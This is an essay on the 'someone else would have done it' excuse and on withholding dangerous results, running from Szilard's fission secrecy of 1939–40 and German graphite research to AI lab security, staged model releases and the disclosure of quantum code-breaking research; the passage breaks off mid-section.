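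The value of a 16-day delay depends on when it occurs. Japan announced its surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and historians still argue about how long it would have held out without the atomic bombs. Delay can also do harm if it prolongs the war or postpones a technology that would have cured people. But the inevitability of an invention means only that abstaining can't prevent it forever. Delaying it can still be worthwhile, just as a doctor's work is worthwhile even though all her patients will eventually die.

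### Beans, bullets and clean hands

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in his paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now no single bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice.

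Glover thought it absurd to call the second raid innocent because of this. He argued that if it takes a hundred such acts to do noticeable harm, each person who performs one has done a hundredth of that harm. His reasoning fits large projects like the Manhattan Project well. Historians estimate that 485,000 people worked on it at some point. Hardly any of them could have delayed it noticeably by leaving, but together they built the bomb.

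Each bandit, however, adds a little to the harm, while a replaceable scientist may add nothing, because a substitute would have done the same. Derek Parfit discussed such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, so if replaceability were a complete excuse, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Ten laboratories that could jointly prevent a disaster are in a similar position, as long as each has some reason to expect the others to cooperate.

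Politicians faced the same problem long before the bomb. Some opponents of abolishing the British slave trade argued that other nations would take over Britain's share. William Pitt, the prime minister, answered in 1792 that if every nation waited for all the others to agree, nobody would ever end the trade.

Bernard Williams described a harder case. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research along faster. Judged only by its results, taking the job seems right. Williams objected that this ignores the fact that George himself would be doing the work, against his deepest convictions. Glover, who put more weight on consequences, had less sympathy for refusing merely to keep one's own hands clean. But George would be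 taking the job to slow the research, not because his choice makes no difference, and he would have to actually slow it.

### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In May of that year he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. By then he had stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. Oppenheimer had said at his 1954 security hearing that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it.

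The two remarks are of different kinds. Technical sweetness is a motive, and it excuses nothing, though it helps explain why it is so easy to find someone else to do the work. In Oppenheimer's version, people argue about what to do with the invention only after they have succeeded, which is a fair description of what happened at Los Alamos.

Hinton's excuse is partly true. Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the method for training neural networks that he helped popularize in 1986. But he kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had lost interest, and in 2012 he and two students built an image-recognition system that won many researchers over. Without him, this progress would probably have come later, perhaps by some years.

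He had a better excuse: he did not expect the danger so soon. He told the *Times* he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. When he won a Nobel Prize in 2024, he gave a reason closer to this excuse. He distinguished regret for doing something you knew was wrong from regret for something you would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly, and said his was the second kind.

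### Why AI companies build what they call dangerous

Tallarita searched Rhodes's history of the bomb for reasons why people build something they think could destroy civilization, and he found that the physicists' reasons resemble those of AI developers. Many of the physicists thought the discovery was inevitable or feared that an enemy would get the bomb first. States also came to treat nuclear weapons as a mark of national power, which made other states want them. And some people understood the danger in theory without quite believing in it. Tallarita admits to this himself. In 2015 he read a book about the risks of superintelligence, and it has not meaningfully changed his life.

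He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will very probably build it. He also suggests that if a technology is inevitable, there is no point in asking whether one should build it. The prediction may be right, but the suggestion doesn't follow from it, because people would still have to decide whether to take part and how soon to let it happen.

AI companies mostly argue that if they didn't build powerful AI, their rivals would. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI later that year. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which calls its position a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers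 at the frontier.

This argument is consistent, because it assumes that the technology will arrive anyway but that who builds it is undecided. But it is a justification, so the companies have to show that they are safer than whoever would have taken their place. Jacob Coxon, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, said on resigning that neither company was acting responsibly.

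The founders of a new company also have the weakest claim to be replaceable. On the earlier figures, a second laboratory raises the chance of success from 60 to 84 percent and halves the average wait, and a third raises the chance to 94 percent. If each founder points to the laboratories that already exist, the field can grow from one laboratory to ten without anyone admitting to having sped it up. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses the industry's "prophets" of promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. This idea is convenient for a company raising money to build superintelligence.

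In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Thompson (2026) finds AI leaders' behaviour bizarre. Amodei has repeatedly called for a global pause, and Altman has said he supports slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond human control, and then most of them went back to work. Thompson imagines a future species concluding that these people suffered from a conviction that they had no choice.

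The arithmetic gives them a partial defence, since it is not hypocritical to want all ten laboratories to stop while thinking that stopping alone would achieve little. But people who say this should do more for a collective pause than sign a letter. They could, for instance, publicly commit to stopping if named competitors do, and accept inspections to prove it. They also have an advantage over Frisch and Peierls, because several of the AI companies' closest rivals signed the same letter, whereas Frisch and Peierls could hardly have written to Heisenberg to propose a joint halt. (Heisenberg later claimed that he had sought something of the kind when he visited Bohr in 1941, but Walker thinks he was trying to learn how far the Americans had got.)

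### When the excuse holds

Replaceability is a good excuse only if the substitute is real, would have acted about as soon, and would have done no less harm. The Columbia physicists of March 1939 meet this test because a team in Paris was already doing the same experiment. Frisch and Peierls don't, because nobody else was close to their result, so they needed a justification. They had a good one in 1940, but by early 1945 it no longer applied to the staff at Los Alamos. A chemist there could still say that someone would have replaced him, but he was jointly responsible for the bomb and now needed another reason to think that building it was right.

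An ordinary engineer at a large AI company is in much the same position as that chemist. If she resigns, the company will probably replace her within months. This is a weaker excuse than it looks, because if her replacement leaves a competing laboratory, that laboratory is short of an engineer and the field as a whole has one fewer. The loss ranges from tiny to considerable, depending on how scarce her skills are.

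The excuse also covers only her doing the work, not how she does it. She can't use it to justify skipping a safety test, because the engineer who would have had her job might have run the test.

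## Did withholding fission results in 1939 and 1940 work?

A laboratory achieves little by withholding a dangerous result that other laboratories can also produce. Physicists working on fission therefore tried to agree to withhold their results voluntarily. Their first attempt, in the spring of 1939, collapsed when Joliot's team in Paris published. On the second attempt, American physicists almost completely stopped publishing on fission in the summer of 1940, about eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

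### Szilard's patent and his plan of 1935

Szilard first tried to control the chain reaction by patenting it in 1934. Weart thinks he chose a patent because a scientist then had no other way to restrict how people used his work. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian, instead thinks Szilard wanted attention and money from the military and technical experts who would have to look at the patent once it was assigned to the government. He thinks Szilard never imagined that a patent would stop the Germans. The British kept the patent secret but did not fund the research.

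In 1935 Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results in the dangerous area only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

The leading British physicists were cool to Szilard's proposal. They doubted his chain reaction and suspected that he had taken out the patent to make money. They also disliked secrecy on principle, because scientists correct each other's mistakes through open criticism. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", and it is hard to blame his colleagues for turning him down in 1935, when they had no experimental evidence for his chain reaction.

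### The letter and the cables

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot before either of them thought of a chain reaction, but a bad cold kept him in bed for a week or more. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer all had the idea independently within about a week of each other.

Szilard's letter to Joliot of 2 February was tentative. He explained that fission might release neutrons, that this could lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists should perhaps prevent publication. But he had reached no definite conclusion, and he was writing mainly so that Joliot would understand a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked Joliot to help another Italian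 refugee, but he did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team could easily conclude that Szilard was speaking only for himself and that Fermi would publish first if they waited.

No cable came for weeks. Lew Kowarski recalled that the team assumed Szilard had given up the idea: "We simply published." Their first note, which reported that fission releases some neutrons, appeared in *Nature* in mid-March.

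The Columbia physicists had sent their own neutron papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When they learned of the French note, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought Joliot would have to withhold his results too if the Americans persisted, since they could read his work without his being able to read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group.

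While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends drafted a cable to Paris, dated 31 March. Victor Weisskopf signed it because he was a close friend of Joliot's colleague Hans Halban. They proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

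Szilard's plan to withhold fission results was better received than he could reasonably have expected. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to support it in Britain, and the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers on the subject. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. The main reply still missing was Joliot's.

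### Why Joliot refused

Joliot discussed the cable at length with Halban and Kowarski, who later recalled several reasons for publishing. They were alarmed by Hitler too, but they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart points out that they were right about the kind of bomb physicists then had in mind, which would have needed many tons of natural uranium. Nuclear power seemed much closer, and they worried about losing credit and funding for it if rivals published first. Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.

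He and his colleagues also doubted that the agreement would hold. Nobody had tried such an agreement before, and as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia were proposing it. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Even if every laboratory complied, manuscripts circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already knew that chain reactions were important. Fermi and Bohr had made the same objection.

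Joliot replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had put out a release about the Carnegie group's work on 24 February. This was a misunderstanding, since the Carnegie physicists had seen a few neutrons that the fragments release seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. But a later release from the same service had described the French discovery as only a confirmation of the Carnegie group's, so Joliot's team had reason to think that the Americans were already making their results public. Szilard cabled back to explain the error and asked again. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and wanted to publish now.

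*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement. This leaves out most of his reasons, some of which would have remained even if no American had published anything.

A second misunderstanding helped end the silence at Columbia. By Szilard's later account, Isidor Rabi visited Illinois and found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber already knew the Columbia results. Szilard had told Goldhaber about them himself, and Goldhaber had promised not to repeat them, but Rabi concluded that the secret was out. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to press.

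### What the French paper set off

On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French team's count of the neutrons released in fission. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson read it and decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

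The French count of neutrons per fission was about one too high, whereas the lower Columbia count had made a chain reaction look barely possible. An accurate French paper might have caused less excitement.

The campaign probably did not come quite as close to success as Weart suggests. He writes that it came within an inch and then failed disastrously, but the March note had already revealed that fission releases neutrons, and any competent laboratory could then try to count them. Silence in April would have delayed the German programme by months at best, and would also have delayed the British work that later persuaded the American government to build the bomb. Szilard wanted to slow Germany without slowing its opponents, so he needed the private exchange of manuscripts to work as well as the public silence.

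### The second attempt

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the American government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

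Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper in which he calculated that a reactor of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. He also used the paper to pressure the government. Einstein warned in a letter, which a go-between forwarded to the White House, that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. In April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

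That spring Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was very low. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time, and Fermi complied.

In late May Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard his paper on making plutonium in a reactor. Turner had not realized that he was describing the easiest way to make a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret and implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, though none existed yet. Turner agreed to delay publication.

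Nobody had asked Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley to delay publishing their discovery of neptunium, and they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Neptunium is the element that forms first when uranium-238 captures a neutron, and it then decays into plutonium. The *Physical Review* published the discovery on 15 June, and physicists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, was by then setting up the arrangement that finally worked. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to a National Research Council meeting in April 1940, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him papers that might be sensitive before printing them. The subcommittee's members reviewed these by mail and decided which were harmless. The rest went only to a small group of researchers.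 Within a few weeks the subcommittee, which had no legal power, controlled everything that American journals published on fission.

Smyth calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication". He adds that most physicists soon joined war projects, so few papers reached the committee anyway. By then Germany had been working on fission for a year, and the basic facts were already in print. The main knowledge the committee could still protect was how to build a reactor and get plutonium from it.

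### Did silence about carbon stop a German reactor?

Weart's largest claim for the campaign is that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published his figure for carbon. German physicists had given up graphite because of a measurement and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Fermi's figure might have led them to look for a mistake in that measurement.

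Physicists describe how readily a nucleus captures neutrons by its capture cross section, an area given in millibarns for carbon (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). A moderator with a smaller capture cross section wastes fewer neutrons. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) collects the values that each side used and compares them with a modern simulation.

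| Who and when | Capture cross section of carbon, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg, from theory, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| The American project, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

Bothe and Jensen measured a block of the best German graphite at 9.2 millibarns. They then burned some of it, found that the ash accounted for 1.7, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to the carbon. A colleague had calculated that a reactor needed a value below 7.8, so 7.5 was uncomfortably close to the limit, and Bothe advised against graphite.

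Much of the absorption came from boron. A boron atom captures slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so the seven boron atoms per million in this graphite captured more neutrons than the carbon did. Bothe missed the boron because some of it escaped as the graphite burned. Fermi had done the same test two weeks earlier and was surprised to find that he had also lost over half the boron.

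Park and colleagues reject the usual story, which Heisenberg encouraged after the war, that Bothe's mistake kept Germany from building a reactor. In April 1941 the physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported that the graphite contained boron, and the German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity. But the army couldn't get purer graphite. Imports of pure American petroleum coke, the raw material for good graphite, had stopped in January 1940, and coke of any kind was scarce because the steel industry needed it. Heating the graphite removed most other impurities but left the boron behind.

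The Americans solved the same problem by finding better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42, physicists visited a small company in Pennsylvania that made graphite from an exceptionally pure local coke. The government then took over the country's largest manufacturer to produce this graphite in quantity. Fermi's encouraging figure of 1940 was close to the truth largely by accident, because he had measured ordinary commercial graphite with a flawed method. German physicists could have learned from that figure that pure graphite was worth looking for, but not where to get it.

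Two other facts weaken Weart's suggestion. Heisenberg had already predicted the right value from theory, but the Germans abandoned it when their experiment disagreed. And Ord reports that Soviet physicists described graphite's good qualities as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940. The Germans seem not to have noticed, although Fermi would have published in the same journal. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention, so the silence may have had some effect. A former student of Bothe's calculated in 1980 that a reactor made with the German graphite could have worked, but Park and colleagues object that it would have been impractically large compared with Fermi's. Overall, boron and coke are more likely than Szilard to have kept Germany from building a graphite reactor.

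Withholding results also hindered the Allies. According to Ord, British physicists measured graphite wrongly too, and dismissed it until the Americans corrected them.

Withholding Turner's paper probably did little to hold Germany back either, since German scientists thought of a plutonium bomb themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley, who discovered plutonium, withheld their papers from early 1941 until after the war. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) suggests that this may have been too cautious, because plutonium was an obvious thing to look for once the discovery of neptunium had been published.

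In 2015, Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI wanted to check the popular story that he had foreseen a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. As MIRI's *New report* summarizes her findings, his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military, but he later succeeded in getting many sensitive results withheld. Grace thinks he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events could have gone. His efforts may have made little difference in practice, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

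This verdict is fair, and it is less critical of Szilard than it sounds. He could not have known in 1940 that Germany would run short of coke, and a precaution can be sensible even if it turns out to be unnecessary. However, in its summary, MIRI goes too far by blaming Joliot's paper for starting several nuclear *weapons* programmes. Weart's evidence is about research programmes, and he is unsure about the Soviet one.

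### What the Soviet Union learned from the silence

Soviet physicists had already learned a good deal from open publications. The February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* drew on recent papers, most of them from abroad, to argue that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235 or in uranium enriched with it.

The absence of papers was informative too. In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet forces, looked through foreign journals for articles on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913")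 adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a bomb.

Flerov's inference was probably not how Stalin's government first learned of foreign work on the bomb. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed on a summary of the British bomb report in September 1941. Ord writes that by early 1942 several spies had reported that Britain, America and Germany were all working on the bomb. He doubts that the Americans could realistically have stopped foreign physicists from noticing their silence.

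Withholding papers in 1940 may have had its largest effect on methods, which nobody could infer from the papers' absence. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and wrongly concluded that any reactor would need enriched uranium. Szilard had realized in July 1939 that lumps of uranium spaced out in graphite would work much better. The Soviets corrected their mistake only in March 1943, when spies reported that reactors could run on natural uranium. They also learned about plutonium from spies that month, nearly three years after Turner wrote his paper. If Szilard and Turner had published in 1940, Soviet physicists might have had both ideas much sooner. But this is uncertain, because they overlooked the neptunium paper until espionage showed them why it was important.

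Secrecy became much stricter once the army took over, but spies defeated it. Ord cites a Soviet estimate that they stole 10,000 typed pages, and reports the common view that the material sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years even without spies.

The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to leave this sentence out, so they deleted it from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the deletion showed them what the Americans wanted to hide.

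### Timing, trust and numbers

Szilard struggled with timing because the evidence for a danger and the paper announcing it tend to appear together. In 1935 he had no evidence, so nobody would make a sacrifice. In February 1939 he told Joliot to expect a cable if physicists agreed on any steps, and he waited for the neutron experiments before sending one. By then Joliot had done the same experiment and published. An agreement made in January to withhold the results, whatever they showed, would have had a better chance of working, but physicists would have had to give something up for a danger that Fermi put at 10 percent.

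Trust in a request to withhold results depended a good deal on who made it. Refugees without permanent posts asked Joliot, while Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences acting through an official body, asked the editors in 1940. The war also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

Breit also promised authors eventual credit, with the original date on each paper, and the journal kept this promise. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared 18 withheld papers for release in March 1946. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, advised him that consulting the project's officials would be prudent, but that neither he nor the authors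 were legally required to do so. Seaborg and McMillan lost five years of public recognition but still shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

Secrecy was difficult to end once it had begun. Wellerstein told Grace that the review of papers turned in stages into the Manhattan Project's military secrecy, and that the people who built the system had expected it to be temporary.

Joliot's doubts were reasonable because a joint silence becomes less likely with each laboratory that has to keep it. If each of *n* laboratories independently keeps quiet with probability *q*, the chance that they all do is *q*ⁿ. When *q* is 90 percent, two laboratories both keep quiet 81 percent of the time, five do so 59 percent of the time, and twenty only 12 percent. For twenty laboratories to have a 90 percent chance of joint silence, each would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable. They would also have to keep quiet about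 every new result. For five laboratories and three results, with *q* at 90 percent, the chance is 0.59³, or about 21 percent.

Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing the neutron experiment in March 1939. On these invented figures, two laboratories had a good chance of staying silent. But the French, like Fermi, believed that physicists everywhere were working on it. A team that thinks it has twenty rivals expects the secret to get out whatever it does, so it has little reason to keep quiet. The laboratories' decisions were therefore not independent, and a public promise from Fermi might have done more to keep the results secret than adding several new members.

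Breit's committee improved the odds of secrecy because laboratories no longer had to be so reliable. Suppose each of the twenty still has a 10 percent chance of submitting a dangerous paper, but reviewers catch 95 percent of such papers. Each laboratory then has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting one into print, and the chance that none does rises from 12 percent to 0.995²⁰, or about 90 percent. Reviewers can also catch a paper like McMillan and Abelson's. The two would have kept any promise of secrecy, but they did not realize that their results were sensitive.

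## Should AI researchers withhold dangerous results?

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the secrecy of 1940 as a precedent for AI. In one of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, he retells how Szilard got Fermi not to publish his results on carbon. Aschenbrenner argues that, as a result, nobody in Germany could correct Walther Bothe's mistake about graphite. The Germans turned to heavy water instead, which "ultimately doomed" their project. He thinks that AI laboratories now hold secrets of similar importance and guard them about as well as a startup guards its software.

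### Fermi's silence as a precedent

The carbon story doesn't support such a large claim. By early 1942 the German army knew that boron had spoiled Bothe's measurement, but still couldn't get graphite pure enough for a reactor.

Fermi is also an odd model for what Aschenbrenner wants. Szilard asked scientists not to publish, but Aschenbrenner himself notes that the leading AI laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024. He worries that spies could steal a model's weights or what he calls algorithmic secrets, the techniques for training better models. He considered protecting the techniques more urgent in 2024, because laboratories were already inventing the ones that later models would depend on, and thousands of people knew them. He wanted companies to vet their staff and confine each secret to the few dozen people who need it. Eventually, with government help, the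 companies would work in offices sealed against eavesdropping and train models in data centres cut off from the internet. This resembles the army's security at Los Alamos, which Soviet spies got through, much more than anything Szilard proposed.

Such measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner replies that a single company may lose to its rivals if it accepts a 10 percent slowdown, but a country is better off keeping 90 percent of its progress than giving all of it away. This reasoning is good if secrecy keeps rivals behind. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they guarded their secrets, and predicted that otherwise they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

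That period ended in mid-2026. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. The lag could be this short because the Americans leaked their techniques, or because Chinese researchers thought of them independently, as German physicists thought of a plutonium bomb two months after Turner.

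Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew a contrary lesson from the 1940s. Their 2021 study of the failed American plan to put atomic energy under international control argues that secrecy damages deliberation and trust. Truman's case illustrates the harm to deliberation, since he learned what the Manhattan Project was making only after he became president, less than four months before Hiroshima. Secrecy also gave Stalin reason to distrust his allies, because he knew from his spies that they were hiding a new weapon from him. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related objection that describing AI as a matter of national security helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe.

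A company could in principle guard its weights closely and still let outside experts debate what its models can do. But security rules meant to stop spies tend to exclude outside critics too, because they also lack clearance.

### Who gains more from publication?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe weigh these effects in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) by asking whether publication gives more help to people who want to cause harm or to people who want to prevent it. The answer depends on how likely each group is to get the knowledge anyway, and on how well each can understand and apply it. It also depends on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Software companies can often release a fix within days, but no similar fix can remove the human body's vulnerability to a nerve agent.

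Their framework is in words, but a rough inequality captures most of it. Let *a* be the chance that attackers would soon get the result without publication, and *A* the harm they could do with it. Let *d* be the chance that defenders would get it without publication, and *D* the harm they could prevent with it. Publishing reduces misuse if

(1 − *d*) × *D* > (1 − *a*) × *A*.

Publishing can only help if attackers are certain to have the result anyway, because the right side is then zero. If there is no fix, *D* is close to zero and publishing can only hurt.

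The Frisch–Peierls memorandum is a clear case for withholding. Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent analysis, so *a* was small, and *A* was the harm from a German atomic bomb. The only defence Frisch and Peierls could suggest was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, and the British government already had the memorandum, so publishing it would have added almost nothing to the left side. Their underestimate of the critical mass strengthens the case, because a German official who read that a bomb needed about a pound of uranium-235 would have thought the project far easier than it was, at least until someone corrected the figure.

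OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, was a much weaker case. In February 2019 the company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had trained their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing and put it online. So *a* was high and *A* turned out to be modest. The delay neither prevented nor caused much harm, and it gave OpenAI practice in considering what a release might do before publishing.

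### Releasing a model to some people first

Companies have since delayed or limited releases in several ways. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Its staff trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, judged that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk, and released the original model's weights in August. OpenAI was more restrictive with Astra, its flagship model of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release it broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

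Releasing a model only to selected users is meant to help defenders without helping attackers. If the makers of browsers and operating systems get a few months with a model that finds software flaws, they can repair many of them before criminals have a comparable model. GPT-2 offered no such opportunity, because there was nothing to repair. But this method makes the company responsible for choosing who counts as a defender. A hospital or small charity running old software needs protection as much as a large technology firm, but is less likely to be selected.

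The companies no longer make these choices alone. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

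### Code-breaking and the memorandum of 1940

The closest recent parallel to the fission papers comes from cryptography. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers have no known way to solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, and researchers have long published estimates of how large it would have to be.

In late 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, that people who estimate what it would take to break real cryptosystems would at some point stop publishing their estimates, and that for all anyone knew they already had. He called this the clearest warning he could give in public. His precedent was nuclear fission. Frisch and Meitner published their explanation of it in *Nature* in February 1939, but a year later Frisch and Peierls sent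 their estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need only to the government.

A few months later, Google tried a compromise. One of its researchers, Craig Gidney, had found a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography, a very common kind, with a tenth of the resources. Some people doubted that he should publish it. According to Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Google settled on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that something exists without revealing it. In March 2026 the company published the size of its circuits (the sequences of operations for the attack) and a proof that it had them, but not the circuits themselves. This was meant to show defenders how urgent the danger was without giving attackers the method.

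André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, took two months to construct circuits about as efficient as Google's. He had read Google's earlier papers, one of which described the key improvement for a different algorithm. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm exploited bugs in Google's proof code to produce a proof that it had better circuits than Google's, though it had none. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood.

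Gidney concluded that Google should have published its solution. Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. A ruthless government also learns from the announcement whom to threaten. Hahn's result didn't create these problems for physicists in 1939 because anyone could read it, but Flerov did learn something when physicists later stopped publishing on fission.

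In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson says that Google's choice made him think of Frisch and Peierls again. The cryptographers and security experts he most respects rejected the comparison. They told him that their field has decades of experience with such discoveries and that the answer is to publish. If publishing frightens people who still use vulnerable systems, they said, those people may need to be frightened. The inequality gives their view some support, because new algorithms that should resist quantum computers already exist. This makes *D* large, whereas it was close to zero in 1940.

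The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, agrees with Gidney about the science but expects institutions to draw the opposite conclusion. Schrottenloher had exact numbers to aim for and earlier papers to follow, and a laboratory that publishes nothing provides neither. Ivezic sells advice on quantum security, so he has an interest in alarming people, but his precedents are real. The British agency GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for 24 years. IBM discovered a powerful code-breaking technique in 1974 and, at the NSA's request, kept it secret until after two academics rediscovered it in the late 1980s. In both cases outsiders made the same discoveries independently, when few people worked on cryptography and none had AI.

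### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic handled three sets of code-breaking results from its AI models differently within five months. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. A second set, published on 30 November, showed that a quantum computer could solve some of the problems that the newest encryption relies on much faster than expected. Anthropic had briefed cryptographers before publishing it.

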